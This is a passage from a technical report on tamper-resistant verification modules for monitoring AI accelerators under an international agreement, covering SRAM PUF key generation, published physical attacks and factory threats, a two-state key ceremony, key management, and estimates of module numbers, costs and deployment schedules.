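The most common commercial type uses SRAM, the ordinary working memory in almost every chip. Each SRAM cell is a loop of two inverters that settles at either 0 or 1 when the power comes on. No two transistors are exactly alike, so most cells have a favoured start-up value, which varies from cell to cell and from chip to chip, as *Building Secure SRAM PUF Key Generators on Resource Constrained Devices* (2019) explains. Some cells are nearly balanced and change their answer from one start to the next. A key with even one wrong bit is useless,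 so the chip needs a procedure called a fuzzy extractor to correct the errors. *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025) describes the common version:

1. At enrollment, the chip reads its start-up pattern *S* and picks a random codeword *D* from an error-correcting code.
2. It stores the helper data *W* = *S* ⊕ *D*, which has a 1 wherever the two differ. Anyone may see *W*.
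3. It hashes *S* to get the key, then erases *S*, *D* and the key.
4. At a later start it reads a slightly different pattern *S*′ and computes *S*′ ⊕ *W*. The result is *D* with an error wherever a cell has changed.
5. It corrects the errors to recover *D*, computes *D* ⊕ *W* to get back *S*, and hashes *S* to get the same key.

The simplest code repeats one bit five times. Suppose five cells start as 10110 and the chip picks the bit 1, whose codeword is 11111. The helper data is then 01001. If the third cell later flips, the chip reads 10010, combines it with the helper data to get 11011, and takes the majority, which is 1.

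If each reading is wrong 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only when at least three of the five are:

10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.0086

This lowers the error from 10 percent to about 0.86 percent, but a 256-bit key would still be correct only about one time in nine. Designers therefore add a second code. The Golay code, for example, turns 12 bits into 24 and can correct any three errors among them. With 22 such blocks, the chip would fail to rebuild its key about once in 900 starts. If only 5 percent of the readings were wrong, it would fail less than once in a million starts, which is a common target for PUFs.

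Measured error rates span this range. Guajardo and colleagues, who introduced SRAM PUFs in 2007, found that about 4 percent of bits changed between readings at a steady temperature, and up to 12 percent changed when the temperature varied widely. A designer can also use only the most stable cells. The 2025 Hamming-code design does this, so its code only has to correct one error at a time.

The amount of helper data depends heavily on the choice of fuzzy extractor. The two-code example uses 2,640 cells and 330 bytes of helper data. *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems* (2026) tested a different construction that needed 30 KiB of helper data to tolerate four wrong bits and 1,600 KiB to tolerate eight, far too much for a small controller.

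### What the helper data gives away

In the five-cell example, anyone who reads the helper data 01001 knows that the cells started as either 10110 or its opposite, 01001. If every cell is equally likely to start at 0 or 1, the two patterns are equally likely, so the five cells yield one secret bit.

Real cells are often biased. *PUF for the Commons* (2023) measured memory in which 59.6 percent of the bits started at 1. Without helper data, an attacker who always guesses 1 is right 59.6 percent of the time, so each cell contributes −log₂ 0.596, or about 0.75 bits of unpredictability. With the helper data, the attacker can pick whichever of the two patterns has more 1s. That guess is right whenever at least three of the five cells started at 1, which happens 68 percent of the time. Each secret bit then has only 0.57 bits of unpredictability, so 256 of them have about 145 in total, and the second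 code gives away more.

Longer repetition codes make the key more reliable but increase this leak. In the 2023 study, the key needed at least five repetitions to get the failure rate low enough, and most of the other settings tested either failed too often or left too little of the key secret. A verification module can make up for the loss by using more cells, since even 16 kilobytes of SRAM contains 131,072 cells. But its designers would have to measure the bias at several temperatures on chips from the production run.

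### Attacks on PUFs

Ruehrmair and Holcomb divide PUFs into weak and strong. A weak PUF, such as an SRAM PUF, has one or a few responses, which stay inside the chip. A strong PUF responds to a huge number of challenges, and a verifier can identify the chip by its responses.

The best-known strong type is the arbiter PUF, in which two signals race through a chain of switches and a circuit at the end records which arrives first. Each bit of the challenge sets one switch to straight or crossed. The difference in arrival time is a sum of small delays, one or two from each stage, with signs that depend on the challenge. A 64-stage PUF therefore has only 65 unknown numbers. In 2010 Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues trained a standard statistical model on 2,555 challenges and answers from a simulated PUF of this size. After a fraction of a second of training, it predicted new answers with 99 percent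 accuracy. Designers have since combined several arbiters or hidden the raw answers, but Bellemare writes that strong PUFs have yet to be shown secure.

This attack doesn't work on SRAM because knowing one cell's start-up value is little help in predicting the next, so the attacker has to read the cells themselves. In 2013, Helfmeier and colleagues in Berlin worked out the start-up value of each cell in a target chip and then made a physical copy. They used a focused ion beam from the back of a second chip to trim or disconnect one transistor in each cell, which forced the cell to start at the value they wanted. The clone gave the same response as the original, and its memory still worked normally.

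A thief who has read the pattern doesn't need a clone, though, because an ordinary computer can derive the key from it. In *Invasive PUF Analysis*, Nedospasov, Helfmeier and colleagues (2013) read such a pattern by scanning the back of a common microcontroller with a laser. The laser creates a tiny voltage where it heats a transistor, and the resulting change in the supply current depends on whether the cell holds a 0 or a 1.

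These results contradict a main argument for PUFs, that opening the chip destroys the key. Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues report in *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions* that an attacker can remove 99 percent of a chip's thickness without changing its SRAM values. Manufacturers want start-up values that survive heat and ageing, but that stability also helps the attacker.

The chip can erase the pattern once it has derived its key, which leaves an attacker less time to read the pattern, but an attacker who can stop the chip's logic can prevent the erasure. Later researchers proposed also measuring how quickly each memory cell loses its contents when the power goes off, so that a clone would have to match those times too. Helfmeier and colleagues favour PUFs that measure the chip's surroundings, such as a protective coating, so that cutting through them changes the key.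 A verification module could measure its whole enclosure in the same way.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel also doubt that keys stored in an accelerator are safe from whoever has it. They propose recognising the hardware by its physical behaviour. This method was up to 100 percent accurate in small tests and could help inspectors notice a swapped chip, but it can't replace a signature on a report.

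### What a dishonest factory can still do

A PUF offers some protection against a factory that makes the chip correctly but wants the key, because the factory can't control or predict the start-up values. The factory could still record them, since they exist as soon as the chip has power and a wafer tester with access to the memory can read them before anybody cuts the test connections. A key from a random number generator has an advantage here because it doesn't exist until the chip makes it.

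A factory willing to change the design has more options. It could build a fake PUF that encrypts the chip's serial number under a secret key and presents the result as the start-up pattern. Each chip would have a different, random-looking pattern, and a few deliberate errors would make it realistic. The factory could compute all the patterns from a list of serial numbers. It could also weaken the random number generator, for example by changing dopants, or add a circuit that sends out the finished key.

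Testing the output can't rule out either a fake PUF or a weakened generator. A statistical test detects only the patterns the tester looked for, so numbers that pass may still be predictable to somebody else. Even an accidental flaw can stay hidden for a long time. *True2F* (Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2018) cites a bug in Infineon security chips that produced weak keys in millions of computers, passports and other devices.

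Inspectors who open sample chips can check that the key circuit takes its input from ordinary memory cells and from a noise source that matches the approved layout. They can also use the laser method to compare what the cells hold at start-up with what the chip reports. Inspectors would have no chance of finding a copied key, but generating keys on the chip forces a dishonest factory to make a physical change, which they have some chance of finding.

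### A key ceremony for two states

The two states can also make the key depend on their own randomness. The procedure below extends one that Dauterman and colleagues designed for a web browser and a USB security token that the browser doesn't trust. It uses the same elliptic-curve arithmetic as Myst, with *G* again as the fixed point.

1. Each state picks a secret random number, *a* or *b*, and computes the point *A* = *aG* or *B* = *bG*. It sends the module and the other state a hash of its point.
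2. The module picks its own secret number *m* and gives out the point *M* = *mG*.
3. The states reveal *A* and *B*, and everyone checks them against the hashes. The public key is *Y* = *A* + *B* + *M*.
4. Each state in turn connects its own equipment to the module and gives it the secret number in private. The module checks that the numbers match the points.
5. The module computes the private key, *x* = *a* + *b* + *m*, and signs a fresh message from each state. Both states check the signatures and register *Y*.

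The signatures in the last step show that the module used both contributions. It had to commit to *M* before it learned anything about *B*, so it can't have arranged for *Y* to match a key that its maker had loaded in advance. If the module instead hashed the three numbers together in private, neither state could tell whether it had ignored their contributions.

Dauterman and colleagues proved that in their two-party version an honest browser gets a properly random key whatever the token does, and that the browser learns nothing about an honest token's private key. The version for two states follows the same reasoning but would need its own proof and strict control of the cables in step 4. Encrypting *b* on its way to the module gives no protection if the state that supplied the module can already predict *m*.

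| Who is dishonest | Can they work out the private key? |
|---|---|
| One state, with a sound module | No, because they lack *m* and the other state's number |
| One state and the factory, which made *m* predictable | No, because they lack the other state's number |
| Both states and the factory, which made *m* predictable | Yes, which matters to third countries that rely on the reports |
| A factory that added a leaking circuit, with anyone able to receive the leak | Yes |

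Each state should destroy its number after the ceremony. With key injection, a rival has to trust the factory to delete its copy of the key. Here, each state deletes its own number and would itself suffer if it failed to.

The module must still store *x*. It could encrypt *x* with a key from its PUF and keep the result in a separate memory chip, which would suit the open design kits that lack flash. But if the PUF is a fake, the factory can work out that storage key, and a prover working with the factory could decrypt *x*. Flashbots recommends combining a PUF with a random number generator so that an attacker has to defeat both. Two states could also each give the module another secret number at the ceremony. The module would burn the combined number into its fuses and hash it with the PUF value to make the storage key. An attacker would then need both the PUF value and a picture of the fuses.

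### Why a leaking circuit still wins

However many parties contribute to the private key, the finished key exists inside one chip, so their contributions don't protect it from a circuit there that can read it.

A rigged chip can leak its private key through the signatures it produces. Common signature schemes use a new random number for each signature, and the chip can keep trying numbers until the last eight bits of the signature match the next eight bits of the key. This takes 256 tries on average, and 32 signatures are enough to reveal a 256-bit key. The signatures remain valid and look random. Gustavus Simmons of Sandia discovered this kind of hidden channel in 1978, while studying a proposed way for the Soviet Union to verify how many Minuteman missiles the United States had deployed.

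In True2F, the browser helps choose the random number, which closes this channel without showing the browser the key. Logging in takes the token 57 milliseconds instead of 23, and a verification module that signs a few reports an hour could easily tolerate the same delay. The prover's equipment could do the browser's job, to stop a module supplied by the verifier from leaking secrets in its reports.

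The remaining channels that Dauterman and colleagues list are response times, hidden radios, and a "magic input" that makes the device reveal all its secrets to anyone who enters it. The magic input is the worst of these for a treaty because the prover has the module in its own building. If the prover's own factory added such a circuit, the prover would only need to enter the right data. Inspecting the silicon is therefore as important with the ceremony as without it, but the ceremony removes the need to trust the random source, which is the part that inspectors would find hardest to check.

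*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, a 1988 paper from Sandia, describes a stronger arrangement in which the host, the monitor and any third party each contribute part of the system and need to trust only their own part. Nobody can forge data undetected unless all the parties collude. This is closer to dividing the key among several chips so that a leak from one does not defeat the system.

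The ceremony also depends on elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer would break. It doesn't carry over directly to the post-quantum scheme ML-DSA, whose private keys consist of small numbers within fixed limits. Adding three valid contributions can produce numbers outside those limits. Until researchers work out a practical substitute, a module could sign each report with both kinds of key, but the states could check only the elliptic-curve key's generation this way.

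### Registering the public key

A sound private key is of little use if the verifier has the wrong public key. The second generation of Sandia's seals sent its public key over the inspected facility's own network. The operator could have intercepted it, substituted its own, and re-signed every later message. Encryption made this harder but relied on a key loaded from outside. In the third generation, a device belonging to the inspectorate signs each seal's public key at a secure location before the seal is installed.

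The monitoring stations for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty also sit on the territory of the states they watch. Craft proposed a public-key system for them in the 1990s in *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System*. Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes a system in which each station generates its keys inside a security token and sends the public half to a certificate authority, which certifies it. If data has an invalid signature, the data centre doesn't use it to detect explosions.

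Two rival states don't need a certificate authority, whose private key would be worth stealing because anyone who had it could vouch for fake modules. Each state can instead keep the entire list of public keys and serial numbers, and accept a report only if its key is on that state's own copy. A million elliptic-curve public keys take up about 33 megabytes. After each day of ceremonies, the delegations would compare fingerprints of their lists and settle any difference while the modules were still in the room.

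*Ensuring High-Quality Randomness in Cryptographic Key Generation* (2013) describes a related risk, that a dishonest device might produce a weak key to discredit whoever signs it. Its protocol prevents this by letting the signer confirm that the key includes the signer's randomness. The two states would have the same protection, because each can check the sum of the points before registering *Y*.

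The ceremony should take place after the module's enclosure is closed, so that nobody can touch the chip while it holds a key. If each module takes ten seconds, 50 stations working around the clock would finish a million in about 2.3 days.

### Revoking and replacing keys

Some modules will break, go missing or show signs of tampering. When a Sandia seal detects an attempt to open it, it destroys its keys and switches to a default key, so the inspectorate can see that something has happened. A verification module should do the same. The states also need a list of revoked keys, with the date each stopped being valid.

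Neither state should have full control of that list. A prover could revoke the key of a module that had recorded a violation, and a verifier could revoke thousands of keys and then complain that it had no evidence of compliance. Either state could be allowed to suspend a key at once, but both would have to agree before discarding any earlier report. A thief might still use a stolen key to forge reports with old dates. Each report could therefore include a hash of the one before it, and both states could keep copies as the reports arrived, so that a backdated forgery would not fit the sequence.

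The modules also need to verify signatures from the two states, for example on software updates. Each module therefore contains a public key for each state. Losing the matching private key can be as damaging as having it stolen, and Richardson warns that a manufacturer that loses such a key may have to recall every device. Each state could split its private key among several officials so that, say, any three of five can use it.

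To replace a key, the states should repeat the whole ceremony with new random numbers. They can't rely on the old key to authenticate the new one, since a thief who had the old key could use it to authenticate a key of his own. If somebody may have read the module's start-up pattern, the states should destroy that module and take another from the sealed spares, because its cells would protect any new key with the same pattern.

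## How many modules are needed and what they cost

The number of modules depends on how many accelerators the two states have and how many each module can monitor. Spares, inspection samples and replacements add to that number. The chip inside each module is usually a small part of the cost.

### The accelerator fleet

Chip companies rarely publish unit sales, so the best counts are estimates. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *What you need to know about AI chips* (updated November 2026) that the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million accelerators by late 2025. Nvidia's chips made up about half of that number and over 66 percent of the computing power.

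The table adds up the quarterly estimates in Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The figures for Nvidia, Google and AMD stop in autumn 2025, so the table uses their third-quarter figures as estimates for the fourth. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a March 2026 cut in the estimate for Amazon's Trainium2, from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million chips. The table spreads this cut proportionally over both years.

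| Maker | Shipped in 2024 | Shipped in 2025 | Main chip in 2025, with price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 3.8 million | 4.3 million | B200, $37,000 |
| Google | 2.2 million | 2.9 million | TPU v6e, $4,100 |
| Amazon | 1.3 million | 1.1 million | Trainium2, $4,000 |
| Huawei | 450,000 | 800,000 | Ascend 910C, $20,000 |
| AMD | 480,000 | 430,000 | MI300X, $12,500 |
| Total | 8.2 million | 9.5 million | |

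These numbers are rough. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the ranges span about a factor of two, and the Amazon estimates are the weakest. The Nvidia figures are better because the company has published some totals. Its chief executive said it had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million Hopper and 2.5 million Blackwell, according to its *Methodology*.

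Nvidia and Google together shipped 2.3 million accelerators in 2023 and about 7.2 million in 2025. Since 2024 the number of chips has grown much more slowly than their computing power, which has risen about 2.5-fold a year, measured by quarterly sales, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Google's supplier shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with about 2.5 times the computing power of the 781,000 that Emberson estimates for a year earlier. The slower growth in chip numbers helps an agreement because the number of modules depends on the number of chips.

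Shipments in 2026 will probably be between 11 and 15 million. The lower figure comes from extending the growth in units from 2024 to 2025, and the higher one from dividing the 2.5-fold growth in computing power by the 1.6-fold yearly improvement in each chip. That would bring the fleet to between 31 and 35 million by the end of the year. The calculations below use 20 million, the latest total based on a published estimate.

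About 72 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips China makes itself. Epoch AI measures this in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power. The world total was about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so China's share would be about 2 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, but includes computing power that Chinese users rent abroad.

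China would need more modules than its share of computing power suggests, because its chips are weaker. Huawei's shipments in 2024 and 2025 and the chips Nvidia designed for the Chinese market add up to about 3 million, or 15 percent of the world's accelerators. Smugglers also brought in chips, which Epoch AI estimates had as much computing power as 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025. If China didn't declare those chips, nobody would fit modules to them.

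### From accelerators to modules

The table below assumes eight accelerators in a server and 72 in a rack, as in Nvidia's most common Blackwell system. For external links, it uses the estimate in Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that 150 FPGAs would be enough for a site with 200,000 GPUs. This estimate allows for 60 terabits of traffic per second, 100 times what Cankaya expects from users' requests and the model's answers.

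The third column includes three additions:

- 5 percent for modules that fail over five years, at the 1 percent a year assumed earlier
- 5 percent for sealed spares
- about 3,600 inspection samples, if each state takes 299 at the start and 299 in each of the next five years

| One module for each | Modules for 20 million accelerators | With spares, replacements and samples | Extra modules a year for 10 million new accelerators |
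|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | 20 million | 22 million | 10 million |
| Server | 2.5 million | 2.75 million | 1.25 million |
| Rack | 278,000 | 309,000 | 139,000 |
| External link | 15,000 | 20,000 | 7,500 |

Laboratories would need to take apart about the same number of modules however many the states bought, so the share taken apart would fall as the number bought rose. It would be almost a fifth if modules were only on external links, and fewer than one in 5,000 if every accelerator had one.

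Using fewer modules also leaves more activity unmonitored. A tap misses any traffic that stays below its level of the network. Cankaya points out that a group of Google TPUs can contain more than 9,000 chips, so a developer could train an entire frontier model without sending anything past a tap placed between groups. Taps on a building's external links capture all data entering or leaving, provided there is no other route, but they can't capture the calculations inside.

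### What one chip costs

If *N* is the number of good chips, the cost of each is

(*D* + *M* + *I* + *nW*) / *N* + *P* + *T*

where *D* is the cost of the design, *M* the mask set and *I* the inspection. The foundry makes *n* wafers at a price of *W* each, and packaging and testing cost *P* and *T* per good chip. The number of wafers is *N* divided by the good chips on each one. A wafer of diameter *d* has room for roughly

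π*d*²/(4*A*) − π*d*/√(2*A*)

chips of area *A*. The second term removes the incomplete ones at the edge.

Foundries negotiate prices privately, so the mask and wafer prices here are assumed round numbers, and a real quote could easily differ by half. The table applies these prices to a 25 mm² chip with an 80 percent yield.

| | 130 nm | 65 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask set | $250,000 | $800,000 | $2 million |
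| Wafer | $1,000 (200 mm) | $2,000 (300 mm) | $3,000 (300 mm) |
| Good chips per wafer | 934 | 2,155 | 2,155 |
| Wafer cost per good chip | $1.07 | $0.93 | $1.39 |
| Mask cost per chip, for 10 million chips | $0.03 | $0.08 | $0.20 |
| Mask cost per chip, for 20,000 chips | $12.50 | $40 | $100 |

For an order of millions, the manufacturing process hardly affects the price, so the states can choose whichever process is easiest to inspect. The 28 nm chip would hold about 15 times as many cells as the 130 nm one, so a designer could make the 28 nm chip smaller.

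FPGAs cost much more per chip. Cankaya puts the price of a mid-range FPGA that can process a 400-gigabit link at about $4,000 and budgets $5,000 to be safe. A 130 nm chip is too slow to replace it. A small FPGA that could replace the controller might cost $50, based on Huang's ratio of 50 to 1.

### Ten million modules

Ten million modules would be enough for every accelerator shipped in 2025 to have one. A 200 mm wafer has room for about 1,170 chips of 25 mm² each, of which 934 work at 80 percent yield. Ten million modules therefore require about 10,700 wafers.

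The rest of the bill depends on further assumptions:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Design and security review | $50 million |
| 130 nm mask set | $0.25 million |
| 10,700 wafers at $1,000 | $10.7 million |
| Packaging and testing at $1 a chip | $10 million |
| Inspection | $80 million |
| Total | $151 million, or about $15 a chip |

The inspection figure covers ten microscopes in each state at $3 million each, and 60 resident inspectors for a year at $300,000 each. Inspection and design together make up 86 percent of the total and cost nearly the same for a smaller order, so the cost per chip rises to about $130 for one million modules and $1,300 for 100,000. A stock FPGA needs no masks or supervised factory run, so it is attractive for small orders, but the states would still have to review the circuit and inspect samples.

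An order of this size would fill 428 lots of 25 wafers, too many for inspectors to follow as closely as the eight-lot run described earlier. If each lot goes through 600 steps and the factory finishes them all in 12 weeks, inspectors would have to follow more than 3,000 steps a day, compared with 57 for the eight-lot run.

Factory capacity is a smaller problem. On 300 mm wafers, the order shrinks to about 4,640 wafers. At its planned 30,000 wafers a month, UMC's new line in Singapore could start that many in under five days, or in about six and a half weeks if UMC gave the project a tenth of the line. Engineers would first have to redraw the 130 nm design for UMC's newer process.

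The next table shows how many 200 mm wafers ten million good chips would need.

| Chip area | 90% yield | 80% yield | 60% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm² | 3,700 | 4,200 | 5,600 |
| 25 mm² | 9,500 | 10,700 | 14,300 |
| 50 mm² | 19,600 | 22,100 | 29,500 |
| 100 mm² | 41,200 | 46,300 | 61,800 |

Larger chips usually have lower yields too, because each is more likely to contain a defect. If random defects cause all the losses, a chip with four times the area has a yield of 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. Ten million chips of 100 mm² would need about 90,500 wafers, more than eight times as many as the 25 mm² version needs. The wafers would still cost only $9 a chip, but a tenth of UMC's line would take more than a year to make them.

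### What the chip price leaves out

Cankaya expects that governments and companies will accept a retrofit only if it costs less than 10 percent of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 percent. One percent of the price is $370 for a B200 and $41 for a TPU v6e. A $15 chip fits either budget, but a complete module with its board, enclosure and installation probably fits only the 10 percent budget. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips costs at least $3 million on most estimates, so a module shared by the whole rack could cost $30,000 and stay within 1 percent.

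Putting an FPGA on every accelerator would far exceed the cost target. At $5,000, a mid-range FPGA would add 13.5 percent to the price of a B200 and cost more than a TPU v6e.

The following estimates are for Colossus 1, an xAI data centre that Cankaya uses as an example. It has 200,000 GPUs and cost about $9.3 billion. The first three rows are Cankaya's, and the others are calculations for this example.

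| Item | Share of the data centre's cost |
|---|---|
| FPGAs and optics on external links ($885,000) | 0.01% |
| Taps on the storage network | 0.3–0.5% |
| Taps on optical links between accelerators | 0.2–1.5% |
| A $250 sealed module for every accelerator | 0.5% |
| One day's lost output during installation | 0.8% |
| Guards for five years | 0.4% |

The $250 covers two chips at $15 each, one from each state, plus $120 for a board and enclosure and $100 for installation. The enclosure's cost is the most uncertain because nobody has mass-produced one that would satisfy two rival states.

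Lost output could cost more than the modules. In Cankaya's example, a group of 256 GPUs earns $100,000 a day, or about $390 per GPU. At that rate, shutting down the whole site for a day would cost $78 million. The owner could avoid most of this loss by fitting modules during planned maintenance or before the GPUs go into service. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were operating, so a large stock of chips is normally waiting to be installed.

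The cost estimate for guards assumes five posts, each with two people around the clock. That takes about 45 employees at $150,000 each a year. Over five years they would cost $34 million, nearly 40 times as much as the equipment on the external links. A site with 10,000 GPUs might need almost as many guards, who would cost about 7 percent as much as the hardware. At sites with fewer than about 7,000 GPUs, guards alone would exceed Cankaya's 10 percent limit. Small sites would have to share guards, rely on sealed modules or fall outside the agreement.

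At a site the size of Colossus 1, external taps with guards would cost about 0.4 percent as much as the hardware. Adding both kinds of internal tap would raise this to between 0.9 and 2.4 percent. A sealed module for every accelerator would cost about 1.7 percent, including guards and a day's lost output. All of these are well below 10 percent, but only the external taps on their own are comfortably below 1 percent.

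Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, suggest that duplicating the security processors might raise the overhead from 5 to 10 percent, which they think would not be prohibitive. An overhead of 10 percent would use up Cankaya's whole allowance, although Aarne and Petrie's figures are illustrative and not a costing. A second chip adds only about $15 to a module, so most of the extra cost would probably come from placing one state's enclosure inside the other's, as they propose.

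### From an agreed design to working modules

The table compares making a new chip for each of ten million accelerators with putting about 7,500 stock FPGAs on the same fleet's external links. The times are rough estimates and assume that each stage starts after the previous one ends.

| Stage | New chip for every accelerator | Stock FPGAs on external links |
|---|---|---|
| Final checks of the layout or configuration file | 3–6 months | 2–4 months |
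| Masks and a first batch | 4–5 months | None |
| Inspecting and correcting the first batch | 2–6 months | 1 month, on purchased samples |
| Main production | 4–5 months | 1–3 months, for boards and enclosures |
| Packaging, X-rays and keys | 2–3 months | 1 month |
| Installation | 6–12 months | 1–2 months |
| Total | 21–37 months | 6–11 months |

If every accelerator needs a module, installation time limits how quickly the modules can be deployed. At half an hour each, ten million modules would take five million hours to install, or a year's work for 2,500 technicians. Five thousand could finish in six months, but the other state would also want its own people watching. The work would involve few companies, since Epoch AI found that five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

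With one module per rack, installation is much quicker. At four hours a rack, 139,000 racks would take 278 technicians one year. The main source of delay would then be any serious fault in the first batch, which would require new masks, about 12 more weeks of fabrication and another inspection. Fabrication would be the main limit on the schedule only if the chip were very large or the foundry gave it very little capacity.

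The states could avoid most of the installation work by fitting modules only to new accelerators, in the factory. If the computing power sold each year kept growing 2.5-fold, chips from before the start date would provide only 16 percent of total computing power after two years. They would also become less useful for training the most advanced models. For leading chips since Nvidia's V100, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. But an agreement that slowed chip production would keep the older chips important for longer.

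Stock parts remove the wait for masks and wafers and bring the schedule close to the weeks or months that Cankaya wants. They help less inside the data centre. Cankaya warns that the optical switches needed to sample traffic between accelerators could be in short supply. Many of the links within a rack are copper, which an optical splitter can't tap. Cankaya expects equipment to tap those links will take at least a year to develop before manufacturing could start.
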